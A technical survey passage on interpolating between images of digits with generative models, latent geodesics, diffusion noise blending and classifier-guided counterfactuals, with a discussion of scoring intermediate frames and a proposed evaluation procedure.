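Suppose a decoder turns a single number z into the two-pixel image g(z) = (z, z²), with no limits on pixel values. All its images lie on a parabola. The codes −1 and 1 decode to (−1, 1) and (1, 1). Averaging these two images gives (0, 1), which lies above the parabola, so no code decodes to it. Averaging the codes instead gives 0, which decodes to (0, 0), a point on the parabola.

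Every frame of a latent interpolation is an output of g, so it lies on the generator's surface. If the code has d numbers, the surface has at most d dimensions. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (Shao, Kumar and Fletcher, 2017) shows that the surface is smooth and has exactly d dimensions if the activation functions are smooth and monotonic and all the weight matrices have full rank. Even then, the surface may intersect itself.

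A point on this surface can be far from all the data. If every training image came from a code below −½ or above ½, (0, 0) would still be on the parabola, but no training image would be near it. The decoder still produces an output for codes in the gap, as Brown and colleagues' single model of all ten digits did.

In Hitzemann's experiments, a straight latent line from a 0 to a 6 gave a smooth transition because it ran between two regions dense with codes. On Fashion-MNIST, a line from a pair of trousers to a sandal crossed an empty region, where the decoded frames were pale mixtures of trouser legs and a shoe sole, much like a cross-fade. Using three numbers per code instead of two let some paths pass through fewer unrelated classes, but the empty region remained.

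A path can also fail by passing through unrelated classes. A line from a dress to a pullover went through a T-shirt, which seems reasonable, and then a bag. On a latent line between two digits, a frame may really show a third digit, which the classifier correctly predicts, whereas on a straight pixel line the classifier may predict a third digit that nobody can see in the frame.

For a diffusion model, the guarantee means almost nothing, because the codes have as many coordinates as the images and there is no low-dimensional surface to stay on. Whether the frames look like digits depends on whether the blended codes resemble the noise used in training.

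### Blending noise

Each coordinate of a Gaussian noise vector is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. In 784 dimensions, the vector's squared length is close to 784, so its length is about 28, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. At the midpoint of two independent noise vectors, each coordinate is the average of two draws and has a variance of ½. The squared length is therefore about 392 and the length about 19.8, more than eleven standard deviations below the typical length. Saito and Matsubara link such short vectors to a loss of fine detail.

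Spherical interpolation keeps the length by following an arc instead of a chord:

z(t) = [sin((1−t)θ) z_a + sin(tθ) z_b] / sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors. For independent noise vectors in 784 dimensions, this angle is nearly always within a few degrees of 90. At 90 degrees, the midpoint is (z_a + z_b)/√2, which again has length 28.

Spherical interpolation is useful only in high dimensions. Two-dimensional codes vary widely in length around 1.25, so a midpoint near the origin is not unusual, and following an arc can even make the path worse. Rygaard, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Likely Geometry of Generative Models*, joined two points of a checkerboard-shaped distribution and measured how unlikely each path was by its negative log-likelihood, which was 2.4 for the straight line and 141 for the spherical path.

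Noise can also be blended in a way that avoids the problem but creates another. Hitzemann trained a diffusion model with 300 noise steps on MNIST, added the same noise pattern ε to both digits, blended the results linearly and denoised the blend. Because the two digits share the noise, it does not shrink. If the digits keep a fraction c of their contrast and the noise has strength n, the blend is

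c[(1−t)a + tb] + nε

This is a noisy copy of the frame on the straight pixel line, so the model has to turn two overlaid digits into one. With too little noise, both digits should remain visible. With too much, the shared pattern ε dominates every frame, which probably explains why Hitzemann saw no change along the path at the highest noise levels. Above roughly step 50, even the end frames stopped resembling the original digits. Steps 30 to 40 gave the best results, but no setting worked consistently. Pairs from the same class, or with similar shapes, gave the most convincing paths.

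### Measuring a latent path by the change in the image

Equal steps in the latent code do not cause equal changes in the picture. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the code. A small step u in the code changes the image by Ju, and the length of that change is √(uᵀJᵀJu). The matrix JᵀJ is called the pullback metric, because it carries pixel distance back into the latent space. For a path of codes z(t),

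length = ∫₀¹ ‖J z′(t)‖ dt and energy = ½ ∫₀¹ ‖J z′(t)‖² dt

A path that minimises the energy is also as short as possible and moves at constant speed. Paths that minimise the energy locally are the geodesics of this metric.

On the parabola, JᵀJ = 1 + 4z², so a latent line at constant speed changes the image more than twice as fast at z = ±1 as at z = 0. It covers 61 percent of the distance from g(−1) to g(0) in the first half of the time. The full path from g(−1) to g(1) has length 2.96, compared with 2 for the straight line in pixel space. Because the latent space has only one dimension, the geodesic follows the same path and shows the same images at a more even pace.

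With two latent numbers, the geodesic can follow a different route from the straight latent line. Shao and colleagues trained a VAE on points from a saddle with height z₁² − z₂² and joined (−3, −3) to (3, −3). On the true saddle, the straight route in these coordinates drops 9 units and climbs back, so it is about 19.5 units long, while a level route through the centre is 8.5 units long. On the VAE's learned version of the saddle, the geodesic was about 35 percent shorter than the straight latent line.

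To find a geodesic, Shao and colleagues start with codes spaced along the straight latent line, hold the two ends fixed, and minimise

½ Σ ‖g(zᵢ₊₁) − g(zᵢ)‖² / δt

where δt is the time between frames. Gradient descent pulls each frame towards the pixel average of its two neighbours, as far as the surface allows. *Metrics for Deep Generative Models* (2017) represents the whole curve with a neural network that maps t to a code, and trains that network to minimise the length.

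Straight latent lines and geodesics differed much less on real images than on the saddle. Shao and colleagues trained VAEs with 32-dimensional latent spaces on celebrity faces and photographed house numbers, and the straight lines were only slightly longer than the geodesics. Shao and colleagues also scored how well distances between images matched labels such as the digit shown. Replacing latent distance with geodesic distance raised the score from 0.764 to 0.778 on faces and from 0.9021 to 0.9025 on house numbers.

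Michelis and Becker (2021), in *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, looked for the straight lines that a curved route would shorten most. They took 1,000 random codes in an MNIST VAE with a two-dimensional latent space and stepped from each in the direction that changed the image fastest. The curved routes they found were on average 10.20 percent shorter than the straight lines. The reduction is probably smaller for a line between two arbitrary digits, since it rarely follows the direction of fastest change. However, their search may not find the shortest curve, so the true geodesics could be shorter still.

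A shorter path is not necessarily more readable, because the pullback metric measures changes in pixels, not how likely each image is. A geodesic will therefore cross an empty region if that is shorter. Hitzemann fitted curved latent paths on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with two goals. Minimising the change between successive frames led one path around the gap between a dress and a sneaker, but another path, from trousers to a sneaker, still crossed it. Keeping the path close to the codes of real images avoided the gap, but took a path from a 6 to a 9 through more classes than necessary. Combining the goals gave the most consistent results, judged by eye on a few pairs.

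A VAE's uncertainty can help keep paths near the training data. The decoder can output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every pixel, and *Latent Space Oddity* (2017) uses both to define a random metric on the latent space. The metric's expected value is J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ, where J_μ and J_σ are the derivatives of μ and σ. If σ rises in regions without training data, entering them makes a path longer, so the geodesic tends to go around them. Ordinary training does not ensure that σ rises there.

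*The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (2021) extends the pullback metric to large GANs and allows any differentiable measure of difference between images in place of pixel distance. Each measure has its own geodesics, so the shortest path between two digits depends on the measure chosen.

### Directions and densities learned from the data

Metric matching, from Bamberger and colleagues, learns which directions run along the data without a generator or a classifier. Training adds noise to an image X to get Y, and a network learns to predict the matrix (X − Y)(X − Y)ᵀ, divided by a multiple of the noise variance, from Y alone. Many clean images could have produced the same Y, so the best prediction averages this matrix over them. When the noise is weak, these images differ almost entirely along the data manifold. Bamberger and colleagues prove that, as the noise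 shrinks, the prediction converges to the projection onto the manifold's tangent space if the data near that point form a manifold.

They trained such a network on MNIST and examined the directions it gave the most weight. One of the strongest was close to a faded copy of the digit. Two others followed the edges of the strokes, so a step along either one shifts the digit. The 50th and 100th directions looked much noisier.

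To walk from image a to image b, they repeat the step

x ← x + ηΓ(x)(b − x)

where Γ(x) is the predicted matrix and η is a small number. This is nearly the rule of Algorithm 1, except that the permitted directions come from the images instead of the classifier's gradients.

Such a path can stall in the same way. Bamberger and colleagues point out that it may never reach b and need not be the shortest path. On the parabola (z, z²), the walk from z = −1 does reach z = 1. On the steeper parabola (z, 2z²), it stops at z ≈ −0.85, because continuing along the curve would first take it farther from the target. If the 3s and the 8s lie on separate pieces of the data, a walk from a 3 would probably end at another 3 that is closer to the chosen 8 than any of the 3s around it.

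Bamberger and colleagues tested MNIST paths only between images of the same digit. Their pictures show one version of a digit deforming smoothly into another, without the ghost images that appear along the straight pixel line, but they don't score these paths. The method is fast. Evaluating the learned matrix took about 1.5 milliseconds on MNIST and about 17 milliseconds on CIFAR-10, where a rival metric that requires the derivatives of a diffusion model took 992 milliseconds.

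Saito and Matsubara do use such derivatives. A diffusion model learns the score, the gradient of the log-density of noisy images. They define the length of a small step as how much it changes the score. Suppose the data have variance 1 along the first of two axes and 0 along the second, and noise adds 0.01 to both. The score at (x, y) is then (−x/1.01, −y/0.01). A unit step along the first axis, where the data lie, changes the score by 0.99, and a unit step along the second changes it by 100. A path that is short by this measure therefore moves little in directions perpendicular to the data.

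Their algorithm inverts both images to 60 percent of the noise schedule and joins the resulting codes with a spherical path. It then adjusts the nine intermediate points over 500 iterations to minimise the summed squared changes in the score. Finally, it denoises the points. They compared the result with straight and spherical paths and with GeodesicDiffusion, an earlier method that favours regions of high density.

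| Path between noisy codes | Variation in density, C-shaped data | FID, animal faces | Error in middle frame, human-pose videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.161 | 119.6 | 0.0046 |
| Spherical | 0.083 | 26.1 | 0.0061 |
| GeodesicDiffusion | 0.107 | 25.8 | 0.0034 |
| Minimal change in score | 0.070 | 21.0 | 0.0020 |

(Lower is better in every column. The last column gives the mean squared pixel error.)

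The video test is the most direct because it has a real middle frame to compare with. The straight path beats the spherical one on this test even though its frames are blurry, probably because squared error penalizes blurry averages only lightly. All the tests on images used closely related endpoints. The animal pairs had to pass a similarity threshold, and the video frames were only two apart. A 3 and an 8 are a harder case because there may be no continuous chain of real digits between them, and Saito and Matsubara did not test MNIST.

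The method of Rygaard and colleagues penalises unlikely images directly. With S(x) = −log p(x), where p is a generative model's density, they minimise

½ ∫₀¹ ‖x′(t)‖² dt + λ ∫₀¹ S(x(t)) dt

In the version for ordinary distance, a small λ gives a nearly straight path, while a large λ pulls the path towards likely images but causes more sudden changes.

These sudden changes can occur between digits because a computer represents the path as separate frames and applies the penalty only at those frames. Crossing a gap of width w in one step adds w² to the quantity being minimized. Placing a frame halfway lowers this to w²/2 but adds the penalty for an unlikely image. The frame stays out of the gap if λ times the extra penalty exceeds w²/2. A sequence of likely frames from a 3 to an 8 may therefore be a few 3s, a jump, and a few 8s. Rygaard and colleagues consider such jumps desirable when the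 data have separate clusters. An evaluation of the path should report the largest distance between neighbouring frames along with the likelihoods.

When Rygaard and colleagues tested animal faces with an energy-based model, which assigns every image an unnormalised density, the likelihood-weighted paths had FIDs of about 150, compared with 180 to 198 for paths from seven other metrics. The advantage was smaller with a diffusion model: paths scored 172.7 when computed in data space and 182.7 in noise space, compared with 184.2 for spherical and 200.6 for straight interpolation. KID, a similar score, was lowest for the straight path, although the uncertainties overlapped. The researchers found no major difference in realism between the diffusion paths.

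High density also doesn't reliably mean that an image is typical. Gaussian noise in 784 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, yet nearly every sample lies about 28 from it. In noise space, Rygaard and colleagues avoid this problem by using the distribution of the vector's squared length instead of the density at a point. In data space, their paths could become blurry, and they had to map the frames to noise space and back to restore detail. Saito and Matsubara similarly found that GeodesicDiffusion smoothed away texture.

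### Steering a generator with a classifier

A counterfactual explanation of a prediction is a changed image that the classifier assigns to a different class, ideally one that differs from the original in ways a person can understand. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) finds one by encoding the original image and repeating the step

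z ← z + η∇_z f(g(z))

until the classifier's output f for the new class is high enough. The path starts at a chosen digit, but its end is any image of the target class, not a particular 8.

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is Jᵀ∇f, where ∇f is the classifier's gradient in pixel space. The image therefore changes by about ηJJᵀ∇f. Multiplying by JJᵀ removes any part of ∇f perpendicular to the generator's surface and scales the rest according to how strongly each direction in the code affects the image. On the parabola at z = 1, a classifier gradient of (0, 1) moves the image by η(2, 4).

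Zaher and colleagues compare several variants of this search. REVISE adds a penalty on pixel distance from the original image. The diffeomorphic counterfactuals of Dombrowski and colleagues omit this penalty and follow only the gradient of the classification loss. If g is a diffeomorphism (a smooth map with a smooth inverse), the code has as many numbers as the image has pixels, and JJᵀ excludes no direction. It only gives more weight to the directions in which the generator's output varies most.

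A third variant, RSGD, multiplies the latent gradient by the inverse of the pullback metric. The image then moves along J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ∇f, scaled by the step size. This vector is the exact projection of the classifier's gradient onto the generator's surface. On the parabola, the gradient (0, 1) projects to (0.4, 0.8), which is one fifth of the plain latent step. With more than one latent number, the two steps can also point in different directions.

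Neither kind of step rules out adversarial results. A generator that can produce fine detail can also produce a picture that still looks like a cat but the classifier labels a dog. Zaher and colleagues found many such pictures with RSGD. They also describe some results of the simpler methods as off the manifold, although the generator produced all of them. They presumably mean that these images don't resemble the data, as with images decoded from a gap.

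Their remedy, perceptual counterfactual geodesics, measures change with the internal features of an adversarially trained network, whose gradients tend to follow visible features. If hₖ(x) is the output of that network's k-th selected layer, the energy of a path is

½ Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ ‖hₖ(g(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(g(zᵢ))‖² / δt

where each weight wₖ is 1 divided by the size of the layer. In the first phase, both ends stay fixed, one at the original image and the other at a real example of the target class. The algorithm adjusts the frames between them to minimise the energy. In the second phase, it releases the far end and adds the loss of the classifier under study. From time to time it looks for the frame nearest the original that already has the new label and makes that frame the new end. The path thus shrinks towards the smallest change that still flips the answer.

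The table gives their results on animal faces. Robust FID is FID computed with an adversarially trained network. The semantic margin is positive when the resulting images lie among real images of the target class in such a network's feature space. RSGD-C is a version of RSGD that measures change with an ordinary classifier's features.

| Method | FID | Robust FID | Semantic margin | Label changed |
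|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 18.5 | 50.1 | −0.48 | 98% |
| Diffeomorphic counterfactuals | 23.5 | 46.7 | −0.14 | 92% |
| RSGD | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.03 | 96% |
| RSGD-C | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 | 94% |
| Perceptual geodesics | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.74 | 95% |

All five methods change the label almost every time, so their success rates don't separate them. The perceptual geodesics clearly give the most convincing images, but they start with a real example of the target class, which the other methods lack. Two of the scores also rest on the same kind of robust features that the geodesics optimise. The gain in ordinary FID, from 12.7 to 8.3, is smaller but less affected by this overlap.

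A classifier can also supply the measure of length for a path between two fixed digits. Michelis and Becker attached a logistic regression to an MNIST decoder and measured each step by the change in the class probabilities. In their example, the resulting path skipped several digits that the ordinary pullback path had passed through, because detours through other classes are longer under this measure. Going from certainty in one class to certainty in another changes the list of ten probabilities by a distance of √2, while going by way of certainty in a third class takes at least 2√2. But the probabilities barely change within a class, so a path can pass through very different 3s and add almost no length. How the images look within a class therefore depends on the generator.

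*SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) applies the classifier's gradients while a pretrained model turns noise into an image. Its "latent trajectory" runs from noise to one finished image, so the intermediate states are noisy codes rather than images on a path between the original and the counterfactual.

### Which model shapes the path

A horizontal path gets its permitted directions entirely from the classifier. The other methods take most or all of their structure from elsewhere:

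| Path | Source of its structure | Contribution of the classifier under study |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal path | Differences between logit gradients | Fixes the permitted directions at every step |
| Latent interpolation or pullback geodesic | Generator, and a distance between codes or images | None |
| Metric matching | Tangent directions learned from images | None |
| Score-based or likelihood-weighted path | Density learned from images | None |
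| Latent counterfactual | Generator | Chooses a direction among those the generator allows |
| Perceptual counterfactual geodesic | Generator and a separate robust network | Helps to place the end of the path |

A path made without the classifier is not evidence of what the classifier has learned, however smooth it looks, but its frames can be good test images. One can run several classifiers on the same decoded frames from a 3 to an 8 and record where each classifier's prediction changes and how abruptly. Many of these frames have strokes of normal strength, unlike those on the straight pixel line, so an odd prediction is harder to attribute to an unnatural image. The conclusions apply only to transitions that the generator produces, so repeating the test with a second generator would be a useful check.

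Latent counterfactuals depend on the classifier, but a search on the generator's surface discards the part of the classifier's gradient that points off that surface. In Bordt and colleagues' experiment, this was by far the larger part for the ordinary classifier. A counterfactual can therefore be readable even if the classifier responds mainly to noise. Repeating the search with a classifier that has random weights would provide a control. If the resulting paths look as much like real digits as the trained classifier's paths do, the generator accounts for their appearance, and only the choice of which strokes to change could reflect what the trained classifier has learned.

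The perceptual geodesics filter the classifier's influence even more strongly, since their measure of length steers them away from changes that fool ordinary networks. This helps someone who wants a plausible picture of the other class. The adversarial pictures that RSGD reaches may be more informative about how a digit classifier fails, because they come from an image generator and the classifier still gets them wrong.

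## Judging the images in between and reporting the result

A "valid" image can mean one that is readable, likely, or confidently classified, and a comparison of paths needs a separate measurement for each meaning. People's answers measure whether an image is readable, stand-ins such as density or reconstruction error estimate how likely it is, and the classifier's own probabilities show how confidently it is classified.

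### Asking people what they see

People who must choose one of ten digits have to name one even when the image is just static, but asking "Is this a digit?" doesn't reveal which digit they saw. Wei and colleagues asked both questions in separate experiments. They first asked 400 people whether synthetic images were digits, and kept the answers of the 276 who passed attention checks. They then trained a small network to predict the share of "yes" answers, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the real shares. In the later experiment, they asked people to name the digit only in images with a predicted share above 0.5.

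Pavlovic and colleagues asked annotators to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit, which covers both questions at once. In one of their scoring schemes, a "yes" has a weight of 1 and an "unsure" has a weight of 0.5. They scaled each annotator's weights to add up to 1, then averaged them over annotators. They added an eleventh class for people who rejected all ten digits.

This average doesn't distinguish an image that every annotator accepts as both a 3 and an 8 from one that half the annotators see only as a 3 and the other half only as an 8. Each digit gets 0.5 in both cases, although nobody found the second image ambiguous. A report should therefore include the individual answers.

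Both studies collected about six answers per image, which is enough to compare datasets but not to judge a single frame. If one person in ten would read a frame differently from the other nine, six people would all agree 53 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for twenty people.

### Stand-ins for likelihood

Distance to the nearest training image is easy to compute, but it favours blends. In the earlier example, a two-pixel stroke sits four pixels farther right in image b than in image a. If a and b are both training images, their average, which shows two faint strokes, is at a distance of 1 from each, while a clean stroke moved halfway is at a distance of 2.

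Reconstruction error is the difference between an image and an autoencoder's copy of it. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) tested how well this and other measures separate ordinary MNIST digits from three kinds of unusual image. A measure scores 1 if it separates them perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance.

| Measure | Ambiguous digits | Corrupted digits | Pictures of clothing |
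|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.62 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Distance from training images in the classifier's features | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

(The last row uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the spread of the training images into account.)

Entropy is best at finding ambiguous digits, and the other two measures are better at finding pictures that are not digits. Weiss and colleagues included ambiguous digits in the training data, so an image can resemble that data and still have two readings. The low scores of the last two measures in the first column reflect this rather than a failure of the measures.

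Reconstruction error also depends on the training set. The error of an autoencoder trained on clothing did not separate digits from clothing at all (0.49), probably because digits are simpler to reconstruct. For latent interpolation, the autoencoder should not be the model that generated the frames, since a generator can usually reproduce its own output.

Density models can give unusual images high likelihoods, so *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020) uses a typicality test, which flags an image if its likelihood is much lower or much higher than normal for the training images.

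### When two digits get 0.5 each

Entropy summarises how widely a classifier spreads its probabilities:

H = −(p₀ log p₀ + p₁ log p₁ + … + p₉ log p₉)

If a classifier gives a frame a probability of 0.5 for 3 and 0.5 for 8, the entropy is log 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, the entropy is log 10, or 2.30 nats. A frame that could be a 3 or an 8 should therefore have fairly low entropy, because the classifier gives the other eight digits almost no probability. So a path with higher entropy does not necessarily have more ambiguous digits on it.

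Neither value shows whether the frame contains a digit. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 MNIST test images with the highest entropy and found 18 that a person might read in two ways. The others included unreadable images and clear digits that were hard for the classifier.

Several networks trained from different random starting weights give more information than one. The entropy of their average prediction splits into two parts:

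entropy of the average = average entropy + mutual information

If every network gives 3 and 8 a probability of 0.5 each, the average entropy is 0.69 and the mutual information is 0. If half the networks are certain of a 3 and half are certain of an 8, the average prediction is the same, but the average entropy is 0 and the mutual information is 0.69. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) associates the first pattern with ambiguous images and the second with images unlike the training data. The same formula can be applied to people's judgments to distinguish people who each see two digits from people who disagree with each other.

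Mukhoti and colleagues also found that a single network's entropy is arbitrary on images unlike its training data. Networks trained on the same data gave the same image low, high or intermediate entropy. On the horizontal paths of Grementieri and Fioresi, the network gave every class a low probability on many intermediate frames, but a second network might be confident about them.

A generative classifier can separate images that fit both digits from images that fit neither, because it estimates the likelihood of the image under each class rather than class probabilities. If one image has a log-likelihood of −100 under both 3 and 8, another has −1,000 under both, and the values for the other digits are far lower, both images get a probability of 0.5 for each of the two digits. But the first image fits both digits much better. Mackowiak and colleagues built such classifiers for ImageNet, with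 accuracies between 67 and 76 percent, compared with 77 percent for a standard ResNet-50.

Entropy can also serve as a score for a whole path. *Remedying uncertainty representations in visual inference through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders* (2024) sums a classifier's entropy over the intermediate images of a digit morph. This total grows with the number of frames, so a comparison between paths should use the same number of frames for each or the average entropy per frame. A low total means that the classifier's answer changes abruptly, regardless of how the frames look.

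### Scores for a whole path

Saito and Matsubara compute perceptual path length as the sum of the LPIPS distances between neighbouring frames. A low value means the path changes the picture directly. They also report the standard deviation of these distances, which is low if the picture changes at an even pace.

A path's LPIPS length depends on the number of frames. LPIPS uses squared differences between features, so spreading a smooth change over twice as many frames roughly halves the total. The length also doesn't measure whether any frame is a digit, and it can miss changes that affect the classifier's output, such as the faint difference between each of Balasubramanian and colleagues' blind-spot images and its target.

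Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images. It passes both sets through Inception v3, a network trained on photographs, and computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features in each set. The distance is

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

FID ignores the order of the frames. A method that shows image a five times and then image b five times produces only real images, so it gets a good FID without producing anything in between. FID is also unreliable for small sets. Saito and Matsubara compared 900 intermediate animal faces with 200 real ones, too few to fully estimate the covariance of the 2,048 features. LPIPS and Inception v3 also both rely on features learned from photographs, which is a problem for digits. Features from a digit network would be more suitable, as long as that network is not the classifier under study.

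Neither score measures whether the path starts and ends at the chosen images. In Saito and Matsubara's tests on animal faces, one method that adjusts the noise codes changed the endpoints by a mean squared error of 0.040, about 20 times the error of spherical interpolation. Saito and Matsubara acknowledge that none of their four measures directly tests whether a path stays on the data manifold.

### People and networks on ambiguous digits

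Wei and colleagues used two methods to steer a diffusion model towards the borders between a classifier's classes. In the first, they guided it towards images for which a single network gave two chosen digits equal probabilities. In the second, they guided it towards images on which two networks disagreed, for example with one giving a high probability to a 3 and the other to a 7. In the recognition experiment, 246 of the 400 participants passed the attention checks.

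They counted an image as a success if the two intended digits received at least 80 percent of the answers and each received at least 10 percent. If one digit received almost all the answers, they counted the image as biased. These two outcomes covered close to 80 percent of the images. The threshold for success is lenient, because with about six answers per image, a single answer for one of the digits meets the 10 percent minimum.

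The success rate varied widely between pairs of digits. More than 35 percent of the images were successes for the pairs 1/7, 1/2 and 4/9, compared with fewer than 3 percent for 1/8, 2/9 and 7/8. A few good-looking images between a 4 and a 9 therefore show little about paths between a 1 and an 8.

The correlation between the entropy of one network, a small VGG, and the entropy of people's answers was only 0.08 before the network was trained on any human answers, and 0.74 afterwards. The first value may be low partly because Wei and colleagues kept only images on which the networks they were steering were either almost evenly split or more than 90 percent confident.

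In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) also made images on which two networks disagree, but they started from random noise and did not use a generative model to keep the images natural. They compared nine MNIST models. Thirty people rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary test digits, giving each digit a probability from 0 to 100 percent. The ratings did not have to add up to 100, so people could accept several digits or none.

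When both models were ordinary classifiers, the images were mostly meaningless to people, even though each model confidently detected a different digit in them. Training one of the classifiers on pictures of non-digits did not prevent this. The model that best predicted people's ratings used a separate variational autoencoder for each digit, but its ratings still matched people's less closely than people's ratings matched each other's. The standard classifiers predicted the ratings better than this model did on ordinary test digits. Adding a second classifier is therefore an easy way to check a path. If the two classifiers disagree about a frame, at least one of them is wrong, but they can also agree on a frame that people cannot read.

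Ambiguous-MNIST, the dataset that Mukhoti and colleagues made by blending codes, contains images closer to those on a latent path. Pavlovic and colleagues had 480 people label about 2,500 of its images and about 3,000 from MNIST:

| Measure | MNIST | Ambiguous-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which all annotators agreed | 60% | 19% |
| Average share of annotators who were unsure about at least one digit | 14% | 42% |
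| Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) | 0.97 | 0.84 |

They deliberately included many difficult images, so agreement on randomly chosen MNIST digits would probably be higher. Agreement was far above chance even on Ambiguous-MNIST.

The dataset's original labels came from a classifier, and other networks could learn them without learning to read the images as people do. On the images that divided the annotators, a small convolutional network trained on the original labels matched those labels 88 percent of the time but matched the annotators' majority answer only 56 percent. Training on the annotators' answers raised agreement with the majority answer to 65 percent.

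Weiss and colleagues built another dataset, with 20,000 training and 10,000 test images, with their method AmbiGuess. They trained separate autoencoders for every pair of digits, so that no third digit could lie between the two clusters of codes, and sampled images from between the clusters. Classifiers trained only on ordinary MNIST gave the two intended digits the two highest probabilities on 32 percent of the test images. Adding ambiguous digits to the training data raised this share to 95 percent. When a classifier labels an image between two digits as a third digit, the cause can therefore be that it wasn't trained on ambiguous images.

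Weiss and colleagues inspected 300 of the images themselves and considered only a few bad. Pavlovic and colleagues chose not to use the dataset because they thought most of its images were half-and-half overlays of two digits' pixels. Nobody has settled the disagreement with a human experiment.

Two studies tested how people respond to blends of images other than digits. In *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026), people and classifiers labelled pictures along a continuum from a duck to a rabbit. Both groups' answers changed fairly smoothly, but people switched closer to the midpoint, while classifiers were biased towards "rabbit". In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2022), people estimated the mixing ratio of straight blends whose two labels they knew. Pavlovic and colleagues cite this work as preliminary evidence that the ratio people perceive in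 a blend does not match the mathematical one. A classifier whose probabilities follow t exactly may therefore also differ from people.

### A procedure for comparing paths

No published study has compared all the main kinds of path on the same digits. The following procedure would do so at modest cost:

1. *Choose the pairs first.* Draw ten random pairs of correctly classified test images for each of the 45 pairs of digits, which gives 450 in total. Use the same pairs for every method, and run walks in both directions. If all 450 walks in one direction arrive, the true failure rate is probably below 1 percent.
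2. *Train several classifiers.* Five ReLU networks with the same architecture and different starting weights would show which results depend on one network.
3. *Sample the frames evenly.* Run the classifier on every step. For pictures and scores, select 21 frames at equal pixel distances along each path. ExactLine can find any changes of answer between two steps.
4. *Record the route.* Report the final distance to the target, the path's length relative to the straight line, and the largest gap between neighbouring frames. Count a walk as successful only if it ends within a distance fixed in advance.
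5. *Record the images and the answers.* For each selected frame, save all ten probabilities, the entropy, the mutual information across the five networks, the distance to the nearest training image, and the reconstruction error and likelihood under independent models. Compare the last three with their values for unused test digits.
6. *Ask people.* Five frames from one path per digit pair, for five methods, make 1,125 images. Twenty answers for each would take 22,500 judgments, fewer than the roughly 33,600 that Pavlovic and colleagues collected. Each person should see only one frame from any path, because earlier frames could influence later answers. Some ordinary digits and some static should be among the images.

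The controls are an untrained network, a noisy starting image and a target that is not a digit. *Categorical Perception* (2020), a precedent for the first, measures how far apart a network's internal responses to neighbouring images are along a continuum from a 4 to a 9. The distance was roughly constant before training and had a clear peak at the boundary between the two classes afterwards. The images were the same both times, so the peak came from training. On a horizontal path, changing the network also changes the images, so the untrained network should be run on the trained network's frames as well as on its own path.

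As the non-digit target, a picture of clothing or a patch of static would be a harder test than the mirrored digits Grementieri and Fioresi used.

Each claim about the paths has a result that would count against it:

- *Training creates the connections between digits.* Walks in untrained networks reach their targets about as often.
- *The connections are specific to digits.* Walks reach clothing or static about as often as they reach digits.
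- *The classifier's response directions separate clean digits from noisy ones.* Walks from noisy images reach clean targets. If they fail in untrained networks too, the separation may be real but does not come from training.
- *The frames in between are digits.* People reject all ten digits much more often than they do for ordinary test images.
- *The classifier reads the frames as people do.* It is confident on frames that people reject or disagree about, or it changes its answer at a consistently different point on the path.
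- *A latent path locates the classifier's boundary between two digits.* The boundary frames look very different when a second generator draws the path.

The table sets out what each kind of path can support if these controls come out in its favour.

| Path | Model consulted | What stays fixed | Typical image between two digits | What one may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight interpolation | None | Direction in pixel space | Two faint digits on top of each other | How the classifier responds to pixel blends |
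| Horizontal path | Classifier | No first-order movement in kernel directions | Ambiguous, often unreadable shape | The response directions can join these two images, which need not share a leaf |
| Fixed-answer path | Classifier | Confidence in the starting class | Double exposure, then a near copy of the target | The classifier misses changes that people see |
| Latent interpolation | Generator | Every frame is an output of the generator | Whole strokes, sometimes a third digit or a pale mixture | What the generator can draw, and how a classifier responds to it |
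| Data-metric path | Tangent directions or density learned from images | The two endpoints, if the method reaches both | Little tested between different digits; may jump from one to the other | Which changes are short under the learned metric |
| Latent counterfactual | Generator and classifier | The starting image, and the generator's range of outputs | The original digit with some strokes changed | Which changes within that range alter the classifier's answer |
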